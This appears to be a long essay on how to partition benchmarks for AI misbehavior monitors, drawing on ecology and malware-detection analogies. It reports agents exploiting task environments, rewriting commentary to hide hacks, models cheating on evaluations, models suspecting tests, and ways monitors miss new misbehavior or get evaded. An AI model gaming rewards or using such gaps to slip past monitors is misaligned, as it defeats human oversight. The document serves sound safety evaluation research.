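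*Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports that a prompted GPT-5.4 separated 3,632 transcripts of agents exploiting flaws in 331 task environments from 2,352 legitimate transcripts with an AUC of 0.97. When the researchers removed the agents' commentary and left only the tool calls and their results, the AUC fell to 0.92, and the share of hacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%. Much of the monitor's success therefore depended on agents writing down what they were doing. Rewriting the commentary to hide the hacking reduced detection most for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as replacing a required algorithm with a simpler one. Detection also varied with the model that did the hacking, so a monitor's score on one agent's transcripts may not hold for another agent's, even if the hacks have the same label.

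Access to reasoning doesn't help every monitor. In Quan and colleagues' experiments, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 responses, but raised the untuned Qwen3.5-4B's AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 on nearly the full collection. Developers can therefore fit what the monitor reads to a benchmark, as they can with the prompt.

The results on AutoMonitor-Bench are more mixed. Yang and colleagues tested 22 prompted models, most of which cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and the models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Safety violations were the easiest category to detect. The models often missed sycophancy and bias, which may leave no obvious passage to quote. Results on specification gaming were in between and varied widely across models. Asking the models to quote evidence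 reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, and it helped little with sycophancy.

It is hard to know how many of these hacks were new to the prompted models, because the datasets are public and Quan and colleagues can't rule out that the models had already read some of them. Both teams also tell the monitor what to look for. Quan and colleagues ask about reward hacking by name, and Yang and colleagues give "Gaming" as an example of a category in the version of their prompt in which they ask for evidence. The high scores are therefore good evidence that a capable model can recognize many variants of a failure that people have already described. They are weaker evidence about a failure that no prompt mentions, although Pramod and colleagues' results with the simple action prompt suggest that a monitor given a general question about harm can detect more than one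 type of misbehavior.

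## Tests against later data and deployed monitors

None of the experiments that held out datasets or kinds of misbehavior tracked how their monitors performed in later use. They show how much a score depends on the split, but not which split's score better predicts later performance. Testing that requires computing both scores in advance and comparing them with the monitor's performance on data that arrive afterwards. Researchers usually approximate this by setting aside the most recent records until the end.

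### Two species in later years

Researchers have run this kind of test on two species, a temperate plant and a fish that migrates from the sea into rivers to breed. They split each species' presence and absence records by date. They fitted four kinds of tree-based model, each with 120 randomly chosen settings, to the earlier records and scored them on those records using several kinds of folds. They then measured each model's AUC on the later records, which is how well it ranked places with the species above places without it.

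Random folds overstated the later AUC by up to 0.16. The table below averages over the four kinds of model. The researchers refitted each model on all the earlier records before the final test. The gap is the average difference between the cross-validation AUC and the later AUC. The correlation measures how closely the ranking of the 120 settings by cross-validation score matched their ranking by later score.

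| Folds | Gap in AUC | Correlation with later scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.104 | −0.02 |
| Spatial blocks, about half the autocorrelation range | 0.069 | 0.00 |
| Spatial blocks, equal to the range | 0.017 | 0.48 |
| Spatial blocks, about 1.4 times the range | 0.033 | −0.28 |
| Groups with similar environments | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Blocks in both space and time, equal to the range | 0.027 | −0.01 |

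The later AUC averaged about 0.74, so random folds must have given an estimate of about 0.84. Blocks that matched the autocorrelation range removed more than 80% of the gap between the two. This is about the most direct evidence ecology offers, and it favors blocking. Larger blocks weren't better, though, which fits what Mahoney and colleagues found when they varied block size on artificial landscapes.

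The evidence on choosing between settings is much less clear, because the averages combine very different results from different kinds of model. For ordinary gradient boosting, random folds ranked the settings better than any blocked split, with a correlation of 0.91. For two other versions of boosting, the correlations with random folds were −0.44 and −0.60. So a split can rank the settings correctly even when its scores are far too high, or rank them badly when its scores are about right on average. The choice of setting made little difference here, since the best setting usually beat the average one by only 2 to 5 points of AUC, and some of those differences are probably noise.

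Two species are too few to support a general rule. The 480 combinations of model and settings used the same records and the same later period, so they are closer to one or two trials than to hundreds. The researchers also note that the climate varied little from year to year over the period they covered. They expect that grouping by environment, which gave the smallest gap here, could do worse when the climate has shifted. The species also stayed the same throughout, which is like testing a monitor on a known type of misbehavior that appears again the next year.

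A forecast can also score well on later data while failing to predict any change. Suppose a species appears or disappears at 5 of 100 sites. A forecast of no change is right at the other 95, even though it misses every change. Likewise, if 95% of next year's misbehavior is of known types, a monitor that misses all the new types could still catch up to 95% of the total. A company that wants to learn from its monitor's later record should therefore count known and new types separately.

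### Malware in time order

Malware detection is a closer parallel to monitoring than the plant and fish examples are. Malicious programs come in families that share code, often because the same people wrote them or because one was copied from another. New families keep appearing, as new types of misbehavior do. Malware creators also have a reason to avoid whatever current detectors catch, while plants don't respond to the models used to map them.

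In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two mistakes in experimental design commonly inflated published F1 scores for Android malware detection. These scores, which reached 0.99, had suggested that the problem was close to solved.

Ignoring dates when dividing the apps is a mistake because the detector can then learn from apps that didn't exist yet when the test apps appeared. Say a new family appears in June and has 500 variants by December. If a random 80% of the year's apps go into the fitting data, the detector learns from about 400 of the variants and is tested on the other 100. But in June a real detector would have had no examples of the family. Fitting on apps from before June and testing on the rest puts all 500 variants in the test set. A random split of agent transcripts has the same fault if developers collected them over a long period.

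Pendlebury and colleagues call the other mistake spatial bias, although it has nothing to do with geography. It means that the mix of malicious and benign apps in the experiment differs from the mix in real use. This matters because F1 depends on the mix. Take a detector that misses 10% of malware and flags 2% of benign apps:

| Share of apps that are malware | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
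| 1% | 0.46 |

The detector is equally good in every row. If a monitor's F1 is 0.94 on a balanced benchmark and 0.46 in use, the whole drop could come from a change in the mix of harmless and misbehaving cases, even if no new types of misbehavior appeared. To compare a random split fairly with a split by date, evaluators have to keep the mix the same in both or use the miss rate and false alarm rate, which don't depend on the mix.

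Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules for avoiding both mistakes and used them to evaluate three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even with continual retraining, detectors may not perform consistently over time. This suggests that adding each newly discovered type of misbehavior to the fitting data may not keep a monitor reliable, although retraining may still be much better than not retraining.

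The software that accompanies the extended version lets researchers choose how far ahead to test, for example over the next three months. The choice matters because later data mixes old families with new ones, and the share of new ones tends to grow with time. A detector's score may mostly reflect families from its training data in the first month, but new families two years later. Plotting the score by month is therefore more informative than reporting a single average, for the same reason that Ploton and colleagues' curve of accuracy against distance was.

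These time-ordered tests show that a score from a split that ignores dates can be a poor forecast of performance on later data. They don't show that holding out whole families would have given a better forecast. To test that, a researcher could take all the apps released before some date, hold out one family at a time, and compare the average detection rate on the held-out families with the rate on families that first appeared after that date. Malware suits this test because analysts eventually identify and label many of the new families. The test would be harder for companies that run AI agents, since nobody may ever discover the cases their monitors missed.

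### What a monitor's record leaves out

A company can review the transcripts its monitor flagged and count the false alarms, but it doesn't know how much misbehavior the monitor missed. Companies have tried to estimate this by comparing the monitor's flags with known cases from another source.

One such source is the company's own staff. According to GovAI, OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI's objection is that this tells us little if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. Here is an invented example of how misleading it could be:

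| | Cases | Flagged by monitor | Reported by staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious misbehavior | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Subtle misbehavior | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The monitor flags all 10 of the cases that staff reported, but only half of the misbehavior that took place.

Ecologists use the same kind of comparison to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later make a second. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. This works only if the fish in the second catch were no more likely than the others to have been in the first. Staff reports don't meet that condition, because the features of a transcript that alarm an employee probably also make a monitor more likely to flag it.

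A perfect record on a few reports is weak evidence that a monitor catches even obvious cases. A monitor that misses a quarter of the cases employees notice still has about a 6% chance of flagging ten out of ten reported cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interprets such figures more cautiously. It built a monitor to find cases where models cheat on its evaluations, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds on how much cheating took place. I think this is the right way to read almost any count from a monitor. Using an estimated miss rate of 20% to turn 80 detected cases into an estimate of 100 assumes that the monitor catches cheating that people overlooked at least as often as cheating they found.

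A second source is more useful if it relies on different signals. In one AISI evaluation that was accidentally impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service while trying to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This triggered a security alert. Network activity can trigger such an alert even if nothing in the transcript looks suspicious, so alerts could reveal cases that both employees and a monitor would miss.

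Users' reactions are another possible source. OpenAI describes a method in which reasoning models read conversations for subtle signs that the AI didn't help the user, even if the user hasn't noticed a problem. The method doesn't need a list of known failures, which helps in finding new types, but it works only if the failure affects how the user behaves. A user might be satisfied with an agent that finishes the requested work but weakens a security setting without telling them.

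### A chain of filters

Even a correct detection rate for the monitor may overstate how much misbehavior people discover. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts get past later filters to a human reviewer. GovAI recommends that companies also report what share of their models' output they monitor, how often reviewers escalate the attacks they see, and how long detection takes.

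These losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' transcripts, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks among them, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they receive. The share of attacks that somebody acts on is then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.51

If the monitor missed 10% of misbehavior, the whole system would miss 49%. All of these figures could be worse for a new type of misbehavior. A reviewer who has never seen agents coordinate through notes in shared software might close such a case as harmless, even if the monitor flagged it.

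OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation before people respond. If each layer received only what the previous one passed on, and each passed on 90% of real cases, about 66% would reach people. To estimate the whole system's performance on an unseen type of misbehavior, the type has to be new to every layer. Holding it out of the probe's fitting data alone is not enough, because people chose the later layers' prompts and thresholds with known types in mind.

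OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to get past the monitoring (red-teaming). The recorded incidents include only misbehavior that something or someone detected. Audits come closest to the probability sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend for maps, provided that the auditors choose transcripts at random. They can find a type of misbehavior that nobody has listed if it is common enough to appear in the sample and the auditors recognize it. Red-teamers can invent new ways of misbehaving, so their results are probably the most informative about new types, but an agent may misbehave in ways that people don't think of trying.

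### Staged attacks

Developers rely on synthetic attacks because they can make as many as they need, including kinds that have never happened. The method they use to generate the attacks can greatly change a monitor's score. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks are representative of real harmful activity.

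If one method generated all the attacks in a benchmark, a held-out type still shares that method with the types in the fitting data, just as PIGuard's test attacks shared a format with its training attacks. A low miss rate on the held-out type might then mean that the method generates attacks that are easy to catch, and the miss rate on attacks from another method might be many times higher.

Some staged transcripts come from letting a model act in an artificial situation, and these can differ from real ones because the model suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of this kind. In one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual or hide its misbehavior more carefully,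 so estimates of a monitor's performance could be too high or too low. However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, April 2026) describes a setup whose runs none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data, though newer models may be better at telling them apart.

### Running an old monitor on new misbehavior

A company could test whether holding out types gives a good forecast. Before deployment, it would record the monitor's scores from a random split and from holding out each type, and save an exact copy of the monitor, including its prompt and threshold. Whenever a new type of misbehavior came to light, it would run the saved copy on those transcripts and record the miss rate. After several new types, it could see which score had better predicted the miss rates.

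The saved copy of the monitor has to predate the discovery, so OpenAI's claim about its revised monitoring and the July 2026 incident doesn't qualify. A prompted monitor can be hard to save if someone else owns the underlying language model, because the owner may withdraw it, as happened with one of the models that Quan and colleagues tested. The company would also have to keep complete transcripts and, if the monitor is a probe, the activations or the means to recompute them.

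A company would need many new types of misbehavior to measure a monitor's average performance on them precisely. In David and colleagues' experiment on malicious prompts, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across held-out datasets. If new types of misbehavior vary as much, a company would need about 30 of them to reduce the standard error of the average AUC to 0.03. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as a new type.

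The miss rate from such a test would probably still be too low. A new type enters the record only once it is discovered, often by the monitor itself. A fairer test would score the saved copy only on types discovered in other ways, such as by a security alert or a random audit. Undiscovered types would still be missing from the count.

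## Partitioning a monitor benchmark, step by step

A company can't wait for 30 new types of misbehavior to appear before it relies on a monitor. It needs a forecast now, and has to get one from the transcripts it already has. The evidence so far suggests a procedure with nine steps, although some have much better support than others:

| Step | Main support |
| --- | --- |
| 1. State which future cases the score is for | A theorem, and simulations of maps |
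| 2. Label every transcript | The later steps depend on it |
| 3. Keep near-copies together | Experiments with prompt detectors and a math benchmark |
| 4. Try to guess source and type from the inputs | Experiments with maps and prompt detectors |
| 5. Report a ladder of splits | Experiments with prompt detectors and monitors |
| 6. Fix the prompt and threshold without the held-out block | Experiments with prompt detectors and monitors |
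| 7. Report every block's score, and the worst | Experiments and standard statistics |
| 8. Keep some types secret for a final test | Mostly argument |
| 9. Say when the score lapses | Analogy with maps, and one experiment on code |

The experiments show that individual steps change a monitor's score or expose a fault in it, but nobody has shown that the whole procedure predicts performance on later misbehavior. Nobody seems to have applied the ecologists' spatial methods, such as distance matching, to a monitor benchmark, so anything taken from mapping is an untested analogy.

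### Steps 1 to 4: describing the data

Step 1 is to write down which future cases the score should apply to, before anyone has seen a score. The description might begin with "transcripts from our coding agents over the next six months." The developer should also specify whether the agents will work in new environments, whether a new model will replace the current one, and whether the score should cover types of misbehavior that nobody has reported yet. A developer who writes the description after seeing several scores can choose one that justifies reporting the best score.

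In step 2, each transcript gets five labels: the type of misbehavior, the environment the agent worked in, the model that generated the transcript, the source (the dataset or team that supplied it) and the seed (the original scenario or prompt behind a set of variants). A transcript that shows two types of misbehavior should stay out of the fitting data whenever either type is held out. Benign transcripts need labels too. One written as the harmless counterpart of a sabotage transcript should move with the sabotage block.

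At this point, it helps to count the transcripts for each combination of type, source and environment. If every sabotage transcript comes from a single environment, the only fix is to collect more data.

Step 3 is to put all the transcripts from one seed in the same fold, along with any others whose text is nearly identical. This is easy to get wrong. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school math questions into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Qiu first split the templates into two parts separately at each difficulty level. But the easier and harder templates came from the same 100 questions, so most of the roughly 35 questions behind the smaller part also appeared in the larger one. Splitting by original question fixed this. The main result hardly changed, but Qiu had to redo the analysis to find that out.

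In step 4, the developer looks for shortcuts. One check is to fit a classifier on only the source and environment labels, like the coordinates-only model of forest biomass. Another is to test whether a classifier can identify the source from the monitor's input, as Fomin's classifier could for malicious prompts. An identifiable source is a problem mainly when the sources also differ in their share of harmful transcripts, so the best remedy is to collect harmful and benign transcripts in similar proportions from every source.

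A similar check works for types of misbehavior. The developer cuts each transcript off just before the misbehavior begins and uses a classifier to predict the type. If the classifier can identify sabotage transcripts from the truncated text, those transcripts share some incidental feature that a monitor could learn too.

### Step 5: the ladder of splits

Next, the developer scores the monitor under several splits, with the same limit on false alarms each time. Here is an invented example:

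| Kept on one side of the split | What the score forecasts | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random split) | A transcript much like the collected ones | 0.95 |
| Seeds | A fresh case of a known type from a known source | 0.92 |
| Sources | A known type from a new source | 0.81 |
| Types | A new type from a known source | 0.70 |
| Types and environments together | A new type in a new environment | 0.61 |

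In this example, near-copies account for 3 points of the random-split score, and familiar sources account for another 11. A company that expects known types of misbehavior from new sources should report 0.81, and one that worries about new types of misbehavior should report 0.70 or 0.61.

The rows for sources and types don't show which of the two matters more, because each averages over different rounds of fitting. A cleaner comparison uses the same test transcripts throughout. For instance, the developer could take the sabotage transcripts from one environment and fit the monitor four times:

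- with other sabotage transcripts and other transcripts from that environment
- without anything from that environment
- without any sabotage
- without either

The developer always keeps the test transcripts, and anything that shares their seeds, out of the fitting data. The developer also drops transcripts at random so that all four fitting sets are the same size. If detection is 0.95 in the first case, 0.90 without the environment and 0.70 without sabotage, the type of misbehavior matters more than the environment for these transcripts. The fourth case, which leaves out both, shows whether detection falls by the sum of the two losses or by more.

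Without this kind of design, it is hard to interpret even a good experiment. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, ran perhaps the most direct test so far of monitors on new types of misbehavior. They fitted a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on 85,164 conversations chosen to exclude seven types of failure. With false alarms at 1%, the version built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. On the excluded types it did much worse:

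| Excluded type | Prompts | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | New | 0.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | New | 0.6% |
| Hiding the use of tools | New | 2.8% |
| Jailbreaks | New | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Familiar | 37.1% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Familiar | 49.9% |
| Trying to control the user | Familiar | 82.7% |

For the last three types, the prompts came from the same collection as those in the fitting data, and only the responses were of a new kind. The guard model caught 57% of these on average, compared with 12% for the four types whose prompts were also new. The prompts probably explain part of this difference, but they may not explain all of it, because the two groups also contain different types of misbehavior.

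In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) separated the two better. Their detectors look for security flaws in C and C++ code, and each test case pairs a flawed function with its repaired version. They set aside whole software projects first, then flaws disclosed in 2024, then patterns of repair that didn't occur in the fitting data. One detector labeled both functions correctly for 39.5% of familiar pairs, 22.5% of pairs with a new pattern, 19.8% of later pairs and 18.9% of pairs from new projects. Guessing would get 25%. Accuracy therefore fell about as much on unfamiliar projects as on unfamiliar patterns.

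Groups can also differ for a reason that none of the labels record. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found that the repository explained about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results, and only about 1% after accounting for how hard each task was. A monitor may likewise score low on a type of misbehavior only because the transcripts of that type are long or subtle.

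Before relying on the score for a held-out type, the developer should check that the fitting data contains no examples of that type. Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of their fitting data for the defining feature of each held-out type. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

### Step 6: choosing the prompt and threshold again

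For each held-out block, the developer has to repeat every choice that the block could have influenced, including the choice of thresholds, which can depend on a few cases. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a test for whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The researchers first set the test's thresholds on the same 14 models they used to evaluate it. When they recalculated the thresholds with each model left out in turn, the test classified 10 of the 14 correctly, and the threshold for passing ranged from 2.97 to 4.55.

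The threshold is the easier choice to protect, because setting it requires only benign transcripts. Feng and colleagues set theirs at the score that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded, so the excluded failures did not influence it. The benign transcripts used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to report false alarms.

Choosing a prompt again for every held-out type takes no extra calls to the language models. Suppose a developer has 45 candidate monitors, as Storf and colleagues did, and each scores every transcript once. To hold out sabotage, the developer picks the candidate that does best on the other nine types and looks up its result on sabotage. The same stored scores work for all ten types. The developer has to exclude from the sabotage round any prompt that mentions sabotage or whose author had studied the sabotage transcripts.

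### Step 7: ten types, worked through

Now take a company with 1,000 harmful transcripts, 100 for each of ten types. All the figures are again invented. The company holds out each type in turn and gets these detection rates:

0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30

The mean is 0.70. If the 1,000 transcripts were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 0.0145

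and a 95% interval would extend about 0.03 either way. That interval is far too narrow for a forecast about new types. Another hundred transcripts of the easiest type would say almost nothing about the hardest one.

Treating the types as the units gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. The ten rates have a standard deviation of 0.217, so the standard error of their mean is 0.217/√10 = 0.069. With only ten values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a margin of 0.155. The average detection rate for types like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.545 to 0.855.

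*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related correction for reading tests with several questions about each passage, and describes it as a sliding scale. Here, the scale would run from counting each type as one observation, if all its transcripts had the same result, to counting every transcript, if transcripts of the same type were no more alike than any others. This example lies in between, and its 1,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 45 independent ones.

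Labeling ten times as many transcripts of the same ten types would shrink the margin only from 0.155 to 0.153. If the company had instead collected 1,000 transcripts covering 50 types, with 20 of each and the same true spread between types, the margin would be about 0.066.

The margin of 0.155 applies to the average over many types. The company may care more about the next type that appears, which will have its own deviation from the average:

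0.70 ± 2.26 × 0.217 × √(1 + 1/10) = 0.70 ± 0.515

A rough 95% range for one further type therefore runs from about 0.19 to the ceiling of 1. The formula assumes a bell-shaped spread, which isn't quite right for rates that can't exceed 1. A simple check avoids this assumption. If the next type is no more likely to be the hardest than any of the first ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, that it is harder than all of them and the monitor would catch less than 30% of it.

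Real benchmarks have the same problem. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score in just 51% of draws. An interval based on resampling whole templates contained it in 85% of draws, still short of 95%.

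Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that the standard intervals for grouped questions are unreliable in small samples. They prefer Bayesian models that explicitly estimate the spread between groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that the standard correction needs about 50 groups, and few monitor benchmarks have nearly that many. The 2.26 multiplier in the example accounts for having only ten types, but it still assumes a bell-shaped distribution, so 0.155 is also approximate.

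Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8% for their guard model, but that includes the familiar test set. Applied to the seven excluded types alone, the same calculation gives an average of 31.3%, plus or minus about 29 points, and the range for an eighth type runs from 0 to 100%. Their experiment clearly shows that a monitor can fail on new types, but its results aren't enough to predict how the monitor would do on the next one.

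The average can also hide which monitor is better for a given purpose. In David and colleagues' larger test on malicious prompts, a design called MultiMax had the best overall accuracy on held-out datasets (82.1%), and a simple linear probe had the worst (77.5%). But the linear probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, while MultiMax caught 6.6%. On a collection of harmless requests that use tools, the linear probe was right 7.3% of the time and MultiMax 99.9%. A company that runs agents would want to know both results.

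Ecologists see milder versions of this. The blockCV software tutorial *Block cross-validation for species distribution modelling* reports AUCs from 0.808 to 0.952 for an ordinary regression model across five spatial folds of data on the same simulated species.

The company should therefore publish all ten rates and point out the 0.30. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 0.22 to 0.40 for 30 detections in 100. For 0 detections in 100, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.037. Both formulas assume that the 100 transcripts are independent, so a type with only five seeds needs a wider interval. The lowest of ten scores is likely to be low partly by chance, so fresh transcripts of that type would probably give a slightly higher figure.

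A company can estimate the spread between types before it builds a new benchmark. Qiu used the results of 10 systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much a typical system's score would vary if the tasks came from two, four or eight repositories. The predictions were within 3% of the median variation for 119 other systems. A company could make a similar prediction from its older monitors' scores on each type.

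### Steps 8 and 9: secret types and an expiry condition

Developers will use the ladder to improve the monitor, so they also need a separate test set, as Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend for maps. For a monitor, that means setting some whole types aside before development starts. Someone outside the team should choose them at random, because the team may pick types that are easy or that it already understands. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can later prove that nobody has swapped the transcripts. Shire and Kim publish checksums for their benchmark's splits.

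A final test on a few types can catch only a large error. Suppose the company in the example keeps two further types secret. Given the spread among the first ten, the average detection rate on those two could be as low as 0.32 without contradicting the forecast of 0.70. The test would expose a monitor that had completely overfitted to the ladder, but not one whose true average was 0.60. It also works only once, because if the team changes the monitor after seeing the result, those types become known types.

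Keeping transcripts secret may not be enough if the company also trains its agents to avoid a monitor's alarms. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a LessWrong post, reports preliminary experiments in which training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and training against the probe sometimes made the monitor less accurate. Secret transcripts from before such training may show misbehavior that the agents have since learned to disguise, so the company would need new transcripts.

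Step 9 is to state how far a new case can be from the fitting data before the score no longer applies. As in the area of applicability method, the developer can measure the embedding distance from each held-out transcript to its nearest neighbor in that round's fitting data. The score doesn't cover a new transcript that is farther from the fitting data than nearly all the held-out transcripts were. If 3% of this month's traffic is beyond that limit, the company can quote its score for the other 97% and should have people review some of the 3%.

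The study of code flaws is the best evidence that such a limit could work, but it also shows the limit's weaknesses. When Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted test functions into ten equal groups by distance from the fitting data, accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest, no better than guessing. But distance predicted individual errors poorly, since a randomly chosen mistake was farther from the fitting data than a randomly chosen correct answer only 59% of the time. The flaws disclosed in 2024 were the farthest from the fitting data on average, yet the detector did better on them (57.4%) than on flaws from new projects (51.7%).

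A transcript beyond the limit isn't necessarily suspicious either. Feng and colleagues used distance as an extra alarm alongside their guard model. This caught more unfamiliar failures, but it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that had only been translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined "familiar" reduced this to 7.6%. So it is probably better to treat distance as a limit on the score than as evidence of misbehavior, and to update the limit as harmless traffic changes.

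The score should also expire when the agent model, the set of tools or the monitor's prompt changes, regardless of distance. Each of these changes calls for a new run of the ladder.

### Objections, and limits of the analogy

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two kinds of behavior, which is a serious problem for step 9. In the code study, the AUC for telling familiar from unfamiliar functions ranged from 0.500 to 0.739, depending on which network layer supplied the embedding. The developer can at least test a distance measure before using it. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a suitable check for discussions between language models, in which two other models rated the similarity of passages from 1 to 5 without seeing the embedding distances. For monitors, the raters should judge how similar the misbehavior is and ignore the topic.

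Another option is to measure dissimilarity without a distance. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) measures how different a map's sample sites are from the places to predict by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has detected no difference between the two sets. A company could compare its benchmark with each month's traffic this way. Steps 1 to 8 don't need an overall distance either, only a way to find near-copies.

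People choose the categories too, and a developer could make a monitor look good by dividing misbehavior into many narrow, closely related types, like forgery and white lies in the deception probes. Feng and colleagues found another such pair in their two sets about deception over tools, where adding one set to the fitting data improved detection on the other. This suggests merging two types if fitting on one greatly improves the score on the other. Where the right grouping is unclear, the developer can report the ladder under both a fine and a coarse grouping. If the score changes a lot between them, the developer should tell readers that it depends on the grouping.

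Some failures won't fit any list of categories. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that looks for misbehavior without such a list. It summarizes each action an agent takes, places similar actions near each other on a chart, and highlights those that are unusually common in one group of agents. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions are misbehavior. Any misbehavior found this way could form new blocks in the benchmark, although the tool would miss anything that all the groups do equally often.

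The analogy with maps is weakest when it comes to sampling, because the ten types are not a sample from a fixed population of future misbehavior. The interval from 0.545 to 0.855 and the 1-in-11 chance both rest on the assumption that the next type will be like a random draw from whatever produced the first ten. If new types tend to be harder to detect, both are too optimistic.

The developer can look for signs of this by ordering the types by discovery date and testing the monitor on each one after fitting it only on earlier types. Each round should use the same number of earlier types, because later rounds would otherwise benefit from more varied fitting data. In the example, if the four types with the lowest rates were also the four most recent, a forecast of 0.70 for the next type would be hard to defend.

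A held-out score could also be too low, because each test version learned from nine types and the final monitor will learn from all ten. The developer can remove 100 random transcripts of other types instead and see how much the scores fall. This measures the effect of having less data but not of having less variety, so the developer can also leave out two types at a time. If scores barely change when the monitor learns from eight types instead of nine, a tenth type probably won't help much.

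*PAIR* (2026) reports both tests for a model that scores the steps of an agent's work to recognize four kinds of error. The model's AUC fell by at most 0.025 when the researchers left out one kind and by at most 0.032 when they left out two. Two of the test sets contained only 22 and 10 errors, but the result suggests that some monitors learn a signal that different kinds of error share.

Variety helped less consistently in Feng and colleagues' experiment. They added six of the seven excluded types to the fitting data together and tested the guard model on the seventh. For comparison, they fitted six guard models, each with only one of the extra types, and counted how many cases of the seventh type at least one of them caught. The combined model did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but for most types the results were similar. The comparison is a little unfair to the combined model,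 because six guard models with a 1% false alarm rate each could together have a rate of up to 6%, so variety may help somewhat more than the results suggest.

Averages matter much less if an adversary can choose how to attack. Someone who knows the ten detection rates will pick the type that the monitor catches 30% of the time, and the average of 0.70 will be irrelevant. The worst score is then the better guide, but it covers only attacks the developer thought of, in the form the developer gave them. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses. No split of a fixed set of transcripts can replace letting people attack the monitor repeatedly and see its responses.

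Finally, a held-out type soon stops being new once a developer publishes it, because other developers will fit their monitors on it and language models will be trained on text about it. Feng and colleagues address this by publishing a restricted set of fitting data with the tests and allowing only monitors built from that set and a pretrained model. The excluded types then stay new to the monitor's fitting data, though newer pretrained models may have been trained on text about them. This works for comparing ways of building monitors, but not for testing a finished commercial monitor or an off-the-shelf model with a prompt, because nobody outside the company that made it can remove a type from what it has learned. To test those, the developer needs a steady supply of new secret types and a record of when each one first became public.
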